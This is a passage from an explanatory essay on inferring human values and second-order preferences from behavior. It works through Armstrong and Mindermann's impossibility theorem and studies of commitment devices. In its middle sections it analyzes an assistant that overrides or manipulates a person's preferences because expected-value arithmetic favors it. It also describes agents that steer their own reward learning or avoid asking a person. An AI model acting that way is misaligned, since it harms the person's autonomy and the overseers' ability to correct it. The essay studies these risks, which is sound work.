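The choice of language is an obvious weak point. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition, making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and also that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice matters less over time because new data eventually outweigh any advantage the language gives a theory. Here all the compatible decompositions predict the same data, so new data can't remove that advantage. A designer could exploit this by building human ideas about values into the language, but that would itself be an assumption about values.

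Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the program. This does not penalize the indifferent planner, which ignores its input and runs the policy once. The greedy planner runs the policy a hundred times if it checks a hundred available actions separately, but it can be almost as fast as the indifferent planner if it may read the reward function's source code. When that code has the form "1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0", the greedy planner runs the policy once and outputs the resulting action.

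Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each absurd pair has one very simple half. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, Mara could have an indifferent planner on tired evenings and a greedy one on rested evenings, with the complexity split equally between the planner and reward function.

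### How people manage it

People often agree about one another's values and mistakes, which needs explaining if behavior alone can't reveal values. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. For example, a friend who hears Mara say she would rather read, and sees her yawning over her phone, assumes that tiredness weakens resolve and that people seldom lie about such things.

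This explains the agreement but doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct, and the disagreements between cultures suggest that people share only some of them. The assumptions are also hard to write down, even though judging a friend's mistakes feels effortless. Recognizing a face feels effortless too, and programmers found it very hard to specify.

### Looking inside: Alice's poker hand

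The theorem covers only behavior, so a machine that could also observe how a person arrives at her actions might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may be calling to win money or to charm Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites.

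Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and runs one of two programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who read the code would conclude that Alice wants to win the money if she runs the first program, and that she wants Bob to win if she runs the second.

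That conclusion depends on what the variables mean. The code contains a quantity labeled as the probability of winning, and the reader trusts the label. A brain has no labels, so an observer would first have to work out which activity represents a chance of winning and which represents a wish. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless there was also a function from the model to beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong left the answer to a later post. The theorem does not cover information about a person's internal mechanism, since that information can distinguish people who behave identically. Later proposals that locate preferences in a person's mental models rely on this, but someone still has to decide which parts of the mechanism count as values.

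### Learning people's biases from data

Other researchers have added assumptions and measured how much they helped. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner instead of specifying it in advance. They simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. Shah and colleagues assumed that each person planned in the same way on every grid. The theorem still applies under this assumption alone, because a person who always pursues R behaves exactly like one who always avoids −R. They therefore also assumed either that the machine was given the true rewards on some grids or that the person was close to optimal.

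The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it optimized for the inferred rewards. Using known rewards on some grids produced an average score of 89.5 percent, and starting from a near-optimal planner produced 86.4 percent. Assuming noisy rationality produced 79.7 percent, and assuming perfect rationality produced 67.0 percent. With neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, the score fell to about zero.

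The version that scored about zero still predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal person's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the same method with the near-optimal start. So an assistant can become better at predicting someone while learning almost nothing about what they want. The gains from learning biases were also smaller than the losses from using an imprecise neural planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner reached 98.1 percent.

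In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in similar simulations that treating a systematically biased person's errors as random noise could be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping one's initial guess. But a bias that the machine models correctly can be informative. In their driving example, a farsighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, while a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, so her mistake reveals her preference. A model that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

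Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person requires knowing that person's true reward function. Researchers anywhere in the field could get that function only through another inference with its own assumptions, and the test would not reveal whether those assumptions were wrong.

Some recent work avoids the difficulty by choosing cases where the values seem obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. With the rewards fixed, the researchers could infer the servers' mistaken beliefs about where to aim. Another study, of people reading serialized fiction, set the value of quitting at exactly zero and measured everything else against it. But closing the app might bring Mara relief or boredom, so zero may be the wrong value for her. Rawat and Rust warn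 that a wrong assumption of this kind yields wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar point about the planner. If people don't choose in the way the method assumes, it still returns a definite reward function, which may differ from theirs.

Such methods can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust report that a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. Assuming competence does little harm there, because most drivers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at it. The assumption is much riskier when people's competence is in doubt. Rawat and Rust also say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether they fail because they can't optimize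 or because they hold false beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that an agent's picture of the world can also be only partly inferred from its behavior. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that recovering a player's exact rewards can be impossible even when the player's limited rationality follows a known formula, and looks instead for rewards that would produce nearly the same responses. Those rewards are enough to predict an opponent, but they don't solve Mara's problem, which is that very different values produce the same responses.

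### Whether language models can supply the missing assumptions

Language models may have absorbed many of the normative assumptions that people share, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people praise, excuse and criticize one another. This would not contradict the theorem, since the writing contains other people's judgments as well as Mara's behavior. Predicting behavior more accurately would not help by itself, because the theorem already assumes perfect prediction.

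The evidence so far is indirect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function, and departures from maximizing it, to the behavior of language models rather than people. The researchers used prompts to give the models 24 preference profiles. The preferences they elicited directly did not consistently explain how the models then behaved in strategic situations. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), researchers put questions from psychology experiments to four leading models, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other. They had to decide beforehand which answers were rational. Neither study tests whether a model can separate a person's values from that person's mistakes.

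Suppose a model could do this as well as a thoughtful friend. If it were told about Mara's evenings and her remark, it might conclude that she values reading and gives in when she is tired, and most people would probably agree. But the model would be judging her by other people's standards. If she is one of the few who say they would rather read but don't mean it, her behavior might not reveal the mistake.

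## Applying the result to changes in a person's values

The reward functions considered so far assign a value to what Mara does in the evening, but not to changes in her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behavior. They do not discuss second-order preferences, but their theorem applies to these too, because a reward function can express such a preference if the state contains enough information.

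### Putting a person's history into the state

If the state includes only whether Mara is tired, a reward function can express that she likes videos on tired evenings, but not any view she has about liking them. If the state also includes how much she currently likes short videos, the function can express a wish not to have this taste by giving a lower number to every evening on which she has it, whatever she does that evening. If the state also includes how she acquired the taste, two December evenings may differ only in that respect. In one case a friend's enthusiasm won her over, and in the other a service learned when she was tired and chose those moments to show her videos. A reward function that gives 1 to the first evening and −1 to the second expresses a preference-change preference.

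Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that the state can contain the whole history, which lets their model cover behavior that depends on the past. Carroll and colleagues also include the history in the state when they reduce scores for whole histories to an ordinary reward function. They set the reward to zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score for the whole history. If the scores fall outside the range from −1 to 1, dividing them all by a constant brings them inside it.

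For any view Mara might have about how her values should change, there is a planner under which that view produces exactly her behavior. This extension is an inference from the theorem, not a result in the paper. It covers only views that can be expressed as numbers, and it does not apply to someone who has no settled view. Here too, observing more of Mara's behavior would not reveal her view, even if the observations included how she would behave if she had never used the service.

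The numbers also have to be assigned from someone's standpoint. If each evening's number reflected Mara's view that evening, as in Bob's case, the total would ignore her January view of a December in which she was happily manipulated. The calculations below therefore use her January view. She may well have stopped acting on it by December, but a planner can include any kind of failure to act on one's values.

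### Thirty evenings with the setting on

Suppose the setting that lets the service shape Mara's tastes is on for 30 evenings, and she never changes it. An evening without the shaping is worth 0 to her.

| Mara's view of the shaping | Value per evening | How she chooses | Total over 30 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | +1 | Picks the better option | +30 |
| She objects to it | −1 | Never changes a default | −30 |
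| She is indifferent | 0 | Leaves things alone without a reason to act | 0 |

All three accounts predict the same behavior over the 30 evenings, so the service may have done her 30 units of good, 30 units of harm or neither. After a year the totals would be +365, −365 and 0, and the evidence would be no better than it was after a month.

An obvious test is to switch the default off for the next 30 evenings and see whether Mara turns it back on. If she leaves it off, she can't both like the shaping and always pick the better option, because she would then have turned it on. But someone who never changes defaults would leave it off whether she missed the shaping or was relieved to be rid of it. A preference for whatever is already in place would also explain both months. If the state records the default, a reward function can give 1 to keeping it and 0 to changing it, and under that function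 Mara chose the better option every time. She could really have this preference, since some people are glad not to have to decide. The difference matters to the service because any default will suit her if she likes whatever is in place, but if she is merely slow to change defaults, the service still has to find out what she thinks of the shaping.

Testing defaults on many users runs into the same problem. Suppose 10 percent of users turn the setting off when it starts on, and 15 percent turn it on when it starts off. If no one would do both, the other 75 percent keep the default either way. A designer who assumes that people rarely go to any trouble to get what they dislike can learn something about the 25 percent who act, but Mara is among the 75 percent who don't.

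A more intrusive experiment might reveal more, but only about a kind of bias that the experimenter has assumed beforehand. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study this in a model where a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. A biased user misperceives some results. Suppose she recognizes 90 percent of successes and mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to her to succeed 60 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6). Her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time. In simulations with up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers that saw only the choices did no better than chance at telling two such users apart.

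Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make the chosen option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures of an option she already believes in and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish the two reliably. But if the biased user overlooks some successes and sees every failure correctly, the test can't distinguish her from an unbiased counterpart, because both react to forced failures in the same way. The model concerns mistakes about results rather than attitudes to influence. Biechy and colleagues add that real people's choices may reflect habits or changing goals, and they expect that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away.

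### When the assistant overrides a person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use their model to describe an assistant that takes control of what a person pursues. Their examples range from manipulative advertisements to drug injections and coercive brain surgery. They add a yes-or-no variable to every state, recording whether the assistant has overridden the person. Once the assistant sets this variable, it never changes, and it affects only the person's behavior. Unless overridden, the person follows their ordinary policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann first assume to be perfectly rational. An overridden person follows whatever policy best serves a substitute reward function the assistant chooses.

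Suppose, for this purpose, that Mara has always valued reading and read every evening, until an assistant turned her into someone who pursues videos with perfect efficiency. An observer who knows how she behaves with and without the override can still explain her behavior in three ways:

- She is rational throughout. She values reading if left alone and videos after an override.
- The override destroys her rationality but, by coincidence, makes her do exactly what she now values, which is watching videos.
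- She values reading throughout, and the override forces her to act against her values.

The only combination that doesn't fit her behavior is that she was rational and valued reading the whole time, because she would then have kept reading.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an override by the person's regret rather than the assistant's. An action by the assistant overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret by that function. If Mara values reading throughout, making her watch videos is an override. If she values videos once the assistant has changed her, she has no regret by her new values and the assistant has served her well. Her behavior fits all three explanations, so the definition separates manipulation from help only after someone has chosen one of them.

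### Why overriding can look worthwhile

A machine that is unsure which explanation is right might weigh them by their probabilities. Let ε be the probability that Mara really would value what she pursues after the override. The expected value of overriding her is then

ε · V(new) + (1 − ε) · V(old),

where V(new) is the total reward by the changed values, and V(old) is what her original values would yield after the override.

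Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 by either set of values, while overriding her is worth 100 by the changed values and 9.5 by her original ones. If ε is 0.01, overriding her scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405, so the machine would override her even though it is 99 percent sure that she doesn't have the changed values. It would do so for any ε above 0.5/90.5, or about 0.0055. The machine can also choose the substitute reward function, so it would look for one that is very easy to satisfy and only slightly lowers the score by her original values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability.

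The example also shows how much the definition of override depends on what counts as "high" regret. Mara's regret, measured by her original values, is only 0.5 out of 10, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not give a threshold.

The machine's preference depends on treating a total of 100 under one set of values as ten times as good as a total of 10 under another. A designer could instead rescale each reward function so that the best attainable total was always 10. Leaving Mara alone would then score 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, while overriding her would score 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 9.505. Rescaling would protect her in this case, but nothing in her behavior shows that it is the right way to compare the two sets of values.

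Rescaling does not help if the person is less than fully rational, as everyone is. Suppose Mara's ordinary behavior scores 8 by her own values when she could score 10. The machine can then gain 2 by overriding her so that she pursues her own reward function perfectly, even if it is certain of her values. By the regret definition, even failing to make her perfectly rational counts as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

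The difficulty arises partly because they extend the person's original values to the overridden states by ignoring the yes-or-no variable. The person then has a view about the results of the override but not about the override itself, which a second-order preference would add. If Mara's original values counted the override as a loss of *d*, overriding her in the first example would score 10.405 − 0.99*d*. This is less than 10 once *d* is above about 0.41, so quite a mild objection would protect her. But the machine would need the value of *d*, and her behavior is consistent with any value, including zero.

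### Letting Mara decide what counts as a mistake

One response is to use Mara's own second-order preferences to identify which parts of her behavior are mistakes. Armstrong sketches this idea in a forum post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. An AI starts with the preferences that a person's behavior reveals and corrects them for bias. The person's higher-order preferences alone determine what counts as a bias, so procrastinating is a bias only if they would rather not procrastinate.

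In the post, third-order preferences can also correct second-order ones. Many people have a second-order preference that their choice between two options not depend on a third that they don't take. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser breaks this rule in a joke where he is offered apple or blueberry pie, orders apple, and switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks it too, but would probably say on reflection that the rule shouldn't apply to cake.

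The difficulty comes when the AI has to learn these higher-order preferences in the first place:

1. To infer what Mara values from her behavior, the assistant must know which parts of that behavior are mistakes.
2. Something she does is a mistake only if her second-order preferences count it as one.
3. Her second-order preferences show only in her behavior, including what she says.
4. That behavior contains mistakes too.

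So the assistant needs her second-order preferences to find the mistakes, and it has to find the mistakes to learn her second-order preferences.

This kind of circularity doesn't always rule out an answer. The assistant could guess at Mara's second-order preferences, use the guess to identify her mistakes, revise the guess in light of them, and repeat until the two agreed. But they can agree in more than one way. Perhaps Mara dislikes her habit of watching videos, in which case spending her evenings that way is the mistake and her remark that she would rather read is sincere. Or she is content with her evenings and dislikes her tendency to sound more bookish than she is, in which case the remark is the mistake. Each account supports itself and fits everything she does and says.

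One could also reject some of the premises. If Mara leaves the setting on because she thinks it controls the volume, she is mistaken whatever her second-order preferences are. An assistant could begin by correcting for such false beliefs, which would partly solve the problem. But her record is so hard to interpret because of tiredness and inertia, which aren't false beliefs. Evidence from the brain would count against the premise that second-order preferences show only in behavior, though someone would still have to say which brain activity was a preference, as with Alice's poker programs.

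### Whether higher orders end the regress

One could also ask whether Mara approves of her second-order preferences. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, since a second-order preference is itself a preference. The theorem applies at every level because the state can include her current second-order preferences as well as her taste in videos, and a reward function can then assign a value to having them.

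Frankfurt's account of free will faces a similar regress. If a desire needs the approval of a higher desire, the higher one seems to need approval as well. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, credits this objection to a 1975 paper by Watson. The lecture notes *frankfurt ii* illustrate the problem with hypnosis. A hypnotist could implant someone's second-order desire, and requiring a third-order desire to approve of it would not help if the hypnotist had implanted that too.

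The philosophers' regress concerns which desires have authority, but an assistant also has less evidence at each higher level. Most people have complained about a habit, but few have said how they would like such complaints to arise. The forum post *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* similarly argues that people training AI systems can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, and that great uncertainty at the higher levels makes learning at the lower ones almost impossible.

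Armstrong stops the regress by limiting preferences to the fourth order, partly because an unlimited series might never produce an answer. His post also lets higher-order preferences override lower-order ones, though he admits that this ranking is a placeholder. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if they would lose their imagination, and he doesn't know how to weigh the two.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* does not rely on a final level. The reason, given in another post, *Learning Normativity*, is that no kind of feedback is perfectly reliable and no level has a perfect measure of success. The proposed system learns at all levels at once and uses what it learns at one level to inform the others. For example, if the assistant learns that Mara dislikes pressure from salespeople, it might expect her to dislike leading questions about her preferences. This is a sensible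 way to use scarce evidence, but it assumes that people's attitudes at one level resemble those at another.

Ashton and Franklin warn that an assistant could also change the higher-order preferences it is trying to learn. They expect second-order preferences to be harder to change than ordinary ones. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. They say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change second-order preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's formula would not discourage the attempt, since the machine may choose a substitute reward function that rewards the override.

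### Learning from data the assistant could not influence

Armstrong's post suggests learning only from data that the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behavior over the past year. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on facts outside the agent's control. For example, an agent that has to maximize the reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence what that function is. If it has to maximize the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to maximize the one that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it again can't influence the function, because nothing it writes now changes what would have been there.

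Their experiments show what can go wrong without this protection. A simulated agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should be a doctor. It loses 0.1 with each move and learns which career is right by asking a parent. In one version, it knows that both parents would say "doctor". But its reward function stays an even mixture of the two careers until it asks, so it takes the money without asking. It scores this at 4.9, but the score for a doctor is −0.1. An agent that had to follow what its mother would say went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Similarly, a service might score better on Mara's presumed approval by never asking her.

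If the service learned Mara's views from the year before she joined, it could not have caused the approval it found there. But the theorem applies to that year's behavior too, and she may never have encountered this kind of influence before. Armstrong considers using what a person would have endorsed that year if asked, but notes that the AI could still influence the answer by choosing which questions to ask.

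Protecting the data does not prevent harm to the person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates each step at −10. An assistant that relies on old data can also reinforce views a person would otherwise have outgrown. For example, if a therapy chatbot learned Charlie's preferences when he approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns after he has begun to doubt them.

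Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to push the process toward a result it prefers. In practice, designers would therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question.

### How far a few assumptions would go

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about people's planners and reward functions will be enough to infer the rest from data. Designers could even assume a person's preference about changes to their values rather than infer it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) does this by limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

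Rawat and Rust count the assumptions needed to infer rewards in the standard model of partly random choice. If a person has *A* possible actions in a state, there are *A* unknown rewards, but the probabilities of the actions give only *A* − 1 independent numbers, because they must add up to one. The analyst therefore has to assume one restriction for every state. If Mara can only leave the setting on or turn it off, it would be enough to assume that turning it off is worth zero in every state. The method also assumes that she has correct beliefs about where her actions lead. That may be reasonable for a driver choosing a route, but here it would mean that Mara knew how the setting would change her tastes.

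An observer who assumes less about a person can infer less from their behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's losses from bad choices become negligible on average, it can infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the others. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. The paper acknowledges that this assumption does not fit people well, since it requires them to estimate the value of every option perfectly.

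An assumption about inertia would make Mara's inaction informative. Suppose the service tells its users what the setting does, and its designers assume that 80 percent of those who object will turn it off, along with 10 percent of those who accept it. If they start with even odds that Mara objects and she leaves it on, the probability that she objects falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent. If they assume instead that only 30 percent of those who object would turn it off, the probability falls only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44 percent. To measure the true share, they would first need to identify a group of people who object, usually by asking them.

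## What people's choices about their own future choices reveal

People sometimes go to some trouble to limit their own future options, such as by locking away their phones or avoiding restaurants whose desserts they would order. Inertia can always explain why someone leaves a default alone, since that takes no effort, but it can't easily explain this behavior. If Mara asked the service to block videos on weeknights, she would be giving up options she could have ignored. The obvious explanation is that she disapproves of something she expects to want or do. Economists have built methods on this idea, and those methods provide the strongest case that behavior can reveal second-order preferences.

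Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies because locking away a phone is also behavior. These methods therefore add assumptions about how people make such decisions.

### Menus and the cost of resisting

A menu is a set of options from which a person will choose later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant to avoid facing the craving.

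For a person who feels no temptation, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so an extra option never does any harm. Gul and Pesendorfer allow for harm by valuing a menu A as

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is how much she values an option if she can commit to it in advance, and v is how strongly it tempts her when the time comes. She then picks the option with the highest u + v. If something else on the menu tempts her more than the option she picks, the difference in v measures how hard it is for her to resist.

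Suppose that for Mara u(read) = 5, u(video) = 2, v(read) = 0 and v(video) = 2.

| Menu | What she does | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | Reads | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| Books and videos | Reads, and resists the videos | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Videos only | Watches | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |

When both are available, reading scores 5 and watching scores 4, so she reads. She would still give up as much as 2 to have the videos removed, because resisting them makes her evening worse by that amount. An observer who saw only her evenings might not realize that removing the videos matters to her, since she reads either way. If the videos had a pull of 4, watching would score 6 and she would watch. The menu with both would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as videos alone.

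Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits this formula exactly when it satisfies four axioms. The first is that she can rank any two menus and her rankings never form a cycle. The second is that the ranking has no sudden jumps. The third, independence, requires that if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third menu C. Together, these three put the values of menus on a common scale on which differences can be compared. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An added option can therefore make a menu worse, but only if it is the most tempting option on the menu.

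An analyst can then recover both functions from the ranking. A menu with one option has no temptation to resist, so its value is u. To find v, the analyst can vary the temptation as long as Mara still chooses to read. If a more absorbing video lowers the value of the mixed menu from 3 to 2.5, its v is 0.5 higher than the first video's. The method can therefore measure how much an option tempts her even if she never chooses it.

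It is less clear whose view u represents. When the person always gives in to temptation, the formula predicts the same behavior as an older model by Strotz, in which a person's tastes change between morning and noon. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the diner as one person with a stable preference, who is better off without the hamburger. In Strotz's model, the morning self restricts a later self who disagrees, and a change is clearly an improvement only if both selves gain. So if Mara blocks the videos in January, we can't tell from her choice whether she is guarding against weakness or overruling her December self, who disagrees.

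A wish for a smaller menu also isn't necessarily a wish to lose the taste, as Frankfurt's physician and his locked drug cabinet show.

### Paying to avoid a story

Most people who restrict their options are presumably afraid of giving in. The formula also allows for people like Mara, who expect to resist but want to avoid the effort. They are hard to identify in everyday life, because someone who gets the smaller menu never faces the temptation. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) describes a way to identify them in a laboratory.

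Each of 120 subjects wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, they had to type the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task gave up payment for one of the five answers.

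Beforehand, the subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and deciding during the task. Half the time, they had to decide during the task regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, a lottery picked the menu, with better odds for those they had ranked higher. Some people who had asked for no access were therefore offered the story anyway.

Forty-three subjects, or 36 percent, ranked the menus as Mara does, with no access first and guaranteed access last. If everyone had ranked at random, about 8 percent would have done so. The share fell to 23 percent when Toussaert counted a preference only if the subject would give up a little money or spend extra time on the task for it. Twenty-seven of the 43 ended up with the choice of whether to read the story, and only one read it. A quarter of the other subjects who had the choice read it.

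The same ranking can arise in another way. Suppose that resisting videos takes Mara no effort, but she expects to give in on two nights out of three. The menu with both is then worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3, as before. To separate these explanations, Toussaert asked subjects to guess whether someone with the same ranking would read the story. Only one of the 43 guessed yes. Those who were curious about the story would pay an average of 20 cents to remove it, compared with 7 cents for the rest. Those who thought they might read it would pay no more than those who didn't. This suggests that they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting, although the sample and the sums are small. Toussaert could not have learned this from the rankings alone and had to ask people what they expected.

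Many subjects did not fit the formula. Forty-one ranked the option of deciding later first, as people who want to keep their options open would, and eight ranked it last, perhaps because they would have felt guilty about reading the story when they could have refrained. Both patterns violate Set Betweenness, so at least 49 of the 120 rankings have no u and v to recover, or at least 30 if one goes by what people would pay.

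A person can feel both temptation and a wish for flexibility. If keeping her options open were worth 2 to Mara, this would cancel out her cost of resisting, and she would pay nothing to remove the videos. Not asking for a restriction is therefore weak evidence that someone is content with her temptations.

### The gym members who committed to going less

Offers outside the laboratory are often harder to evaluate, so mistakes matter more. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) gave 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least eight times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment never pays more than the certain one, so people who choose it seem to want an incentive to go. Sixty-four percent chose it, compared with 49 percent when the target was 12 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

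The researchers also offered $80 on the condition that the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few people struggle to stay away from the gym, yet between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the threshold. Carrera and colleagues later reported that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. They checked whether people had confused the two offers and concluded that people had not.

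Their explanation is that some people misjudge what such an offer is worth, while others like to say yes or assume that a researcher would only offer them something valuable. Mistakes don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 percent will take it, and most of those who take it won't want it.

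People may also overestimate their resolve. Carrera and colleagues estimate that when the time came to exercise, members gave its later benefits 55 percent of the weight they had given them in advance, though they had expected to give them 84 percent. They also estimate that taking the contracts left members worse off by an average of about $8 to $19, depending on the target. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on saving, low-income customers chose their own savings plans and the penalties for abandoning them. Fifty-five percent defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to make them stick to the plan. Such a customer may sincerely want to become a saver and still choose a contract that harms her.

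Greater self-knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more willing to commit. Some of the gym members learned how often they had gone in the past and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them less likely to take the contracts for going more. The reason may be that anyone who realizes she could miss the target also realizes she could lose $80. Uncertainty about illness or work has the same effect. A person can therefore strongly wish to change and still have good reason to refuse the contract.

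Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure how much a person would pay for a push to change her behavior. Suppose a gym member expects to go eight times and someone offers her an extra dollar per visit. If she doesn't want to change her behavior, the offer is worth about $8 to her. If she values it at $10, the extra $2 is what she would pay for the push. Because this measure is an amount rather than a yes or no, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out across a large group. On average, the members valued getting their future selves to the gym at between $1.78 and $3.00 per visit. But the figures for individuals are noisy, and an assistant that serves Mara needs to know what she wants, not the average for people like her.

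### Limits that people keep for twelve weeks

Phones offer better evidence because people can restrict themselves repeatedly. For a 2020 experiment described in *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. Some could also use the app to set daily limits for other apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it on the spot.

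Limits were optional, but 78 percent of the participants who could set them chose limits that restricted their use, and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, participants' use of social media, browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, they valued three more weeks of access to the limits at $4.20.

Allcott and colleagues give several reasons why the problems with gym contracts are less serious for phone limits. A person may accept one unfamiliar contract by mistake, but she is less likely to keep a limit for three months by mistake. People who used the limits more also tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use. An independent measure, similar to the one Carrera and colleagues prefer, indicated an even stronger wish for self-control.

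Participants probably still felt some pressure to please the researchers. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) acknowledge that their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and that just offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. Even so, this evidence that people disapprove of some of what they do in the evening is much better than the evidence from the gym contracts.

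To estimate how much use is excessive, Allcott and colleagues count any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem. By that definition, self-control problems account for 31 percent of use. Favoring the earlier view over the later one is a normative assumption, which Gul and Pesendorfer also make when they judge the diner's welfare by her morning ranking.

The experiment also bears on whether people accept changes in their tastes. Another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and over the next three weeks they used them 12 minutes a day less. Using the apps less had made them want the apps less, and they had predicted this quite accurately.

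However, they hardly acted on what they knew. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance and could have made the money easier to earn by cutting down early. Their early reduction was at most slight, about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take their future habits fully into account. So even if Mara knows that watching videos will make her like them more, continuing to watch doesn't show that she accepts the change. She may be choosing tonight's entertainment without thinking much about next year's tastes.

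### An employer who changes her mind twice

Past changes in a person's preferences provide a different kind of evidence. In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022) ask when a series of such changes appears to result from a stable second-order preference. They note that in Nehring's (2006) earlier work on choices among menus, second-order preferences served only as a means of self-control. In their own model, these preferences can express any kind of value.

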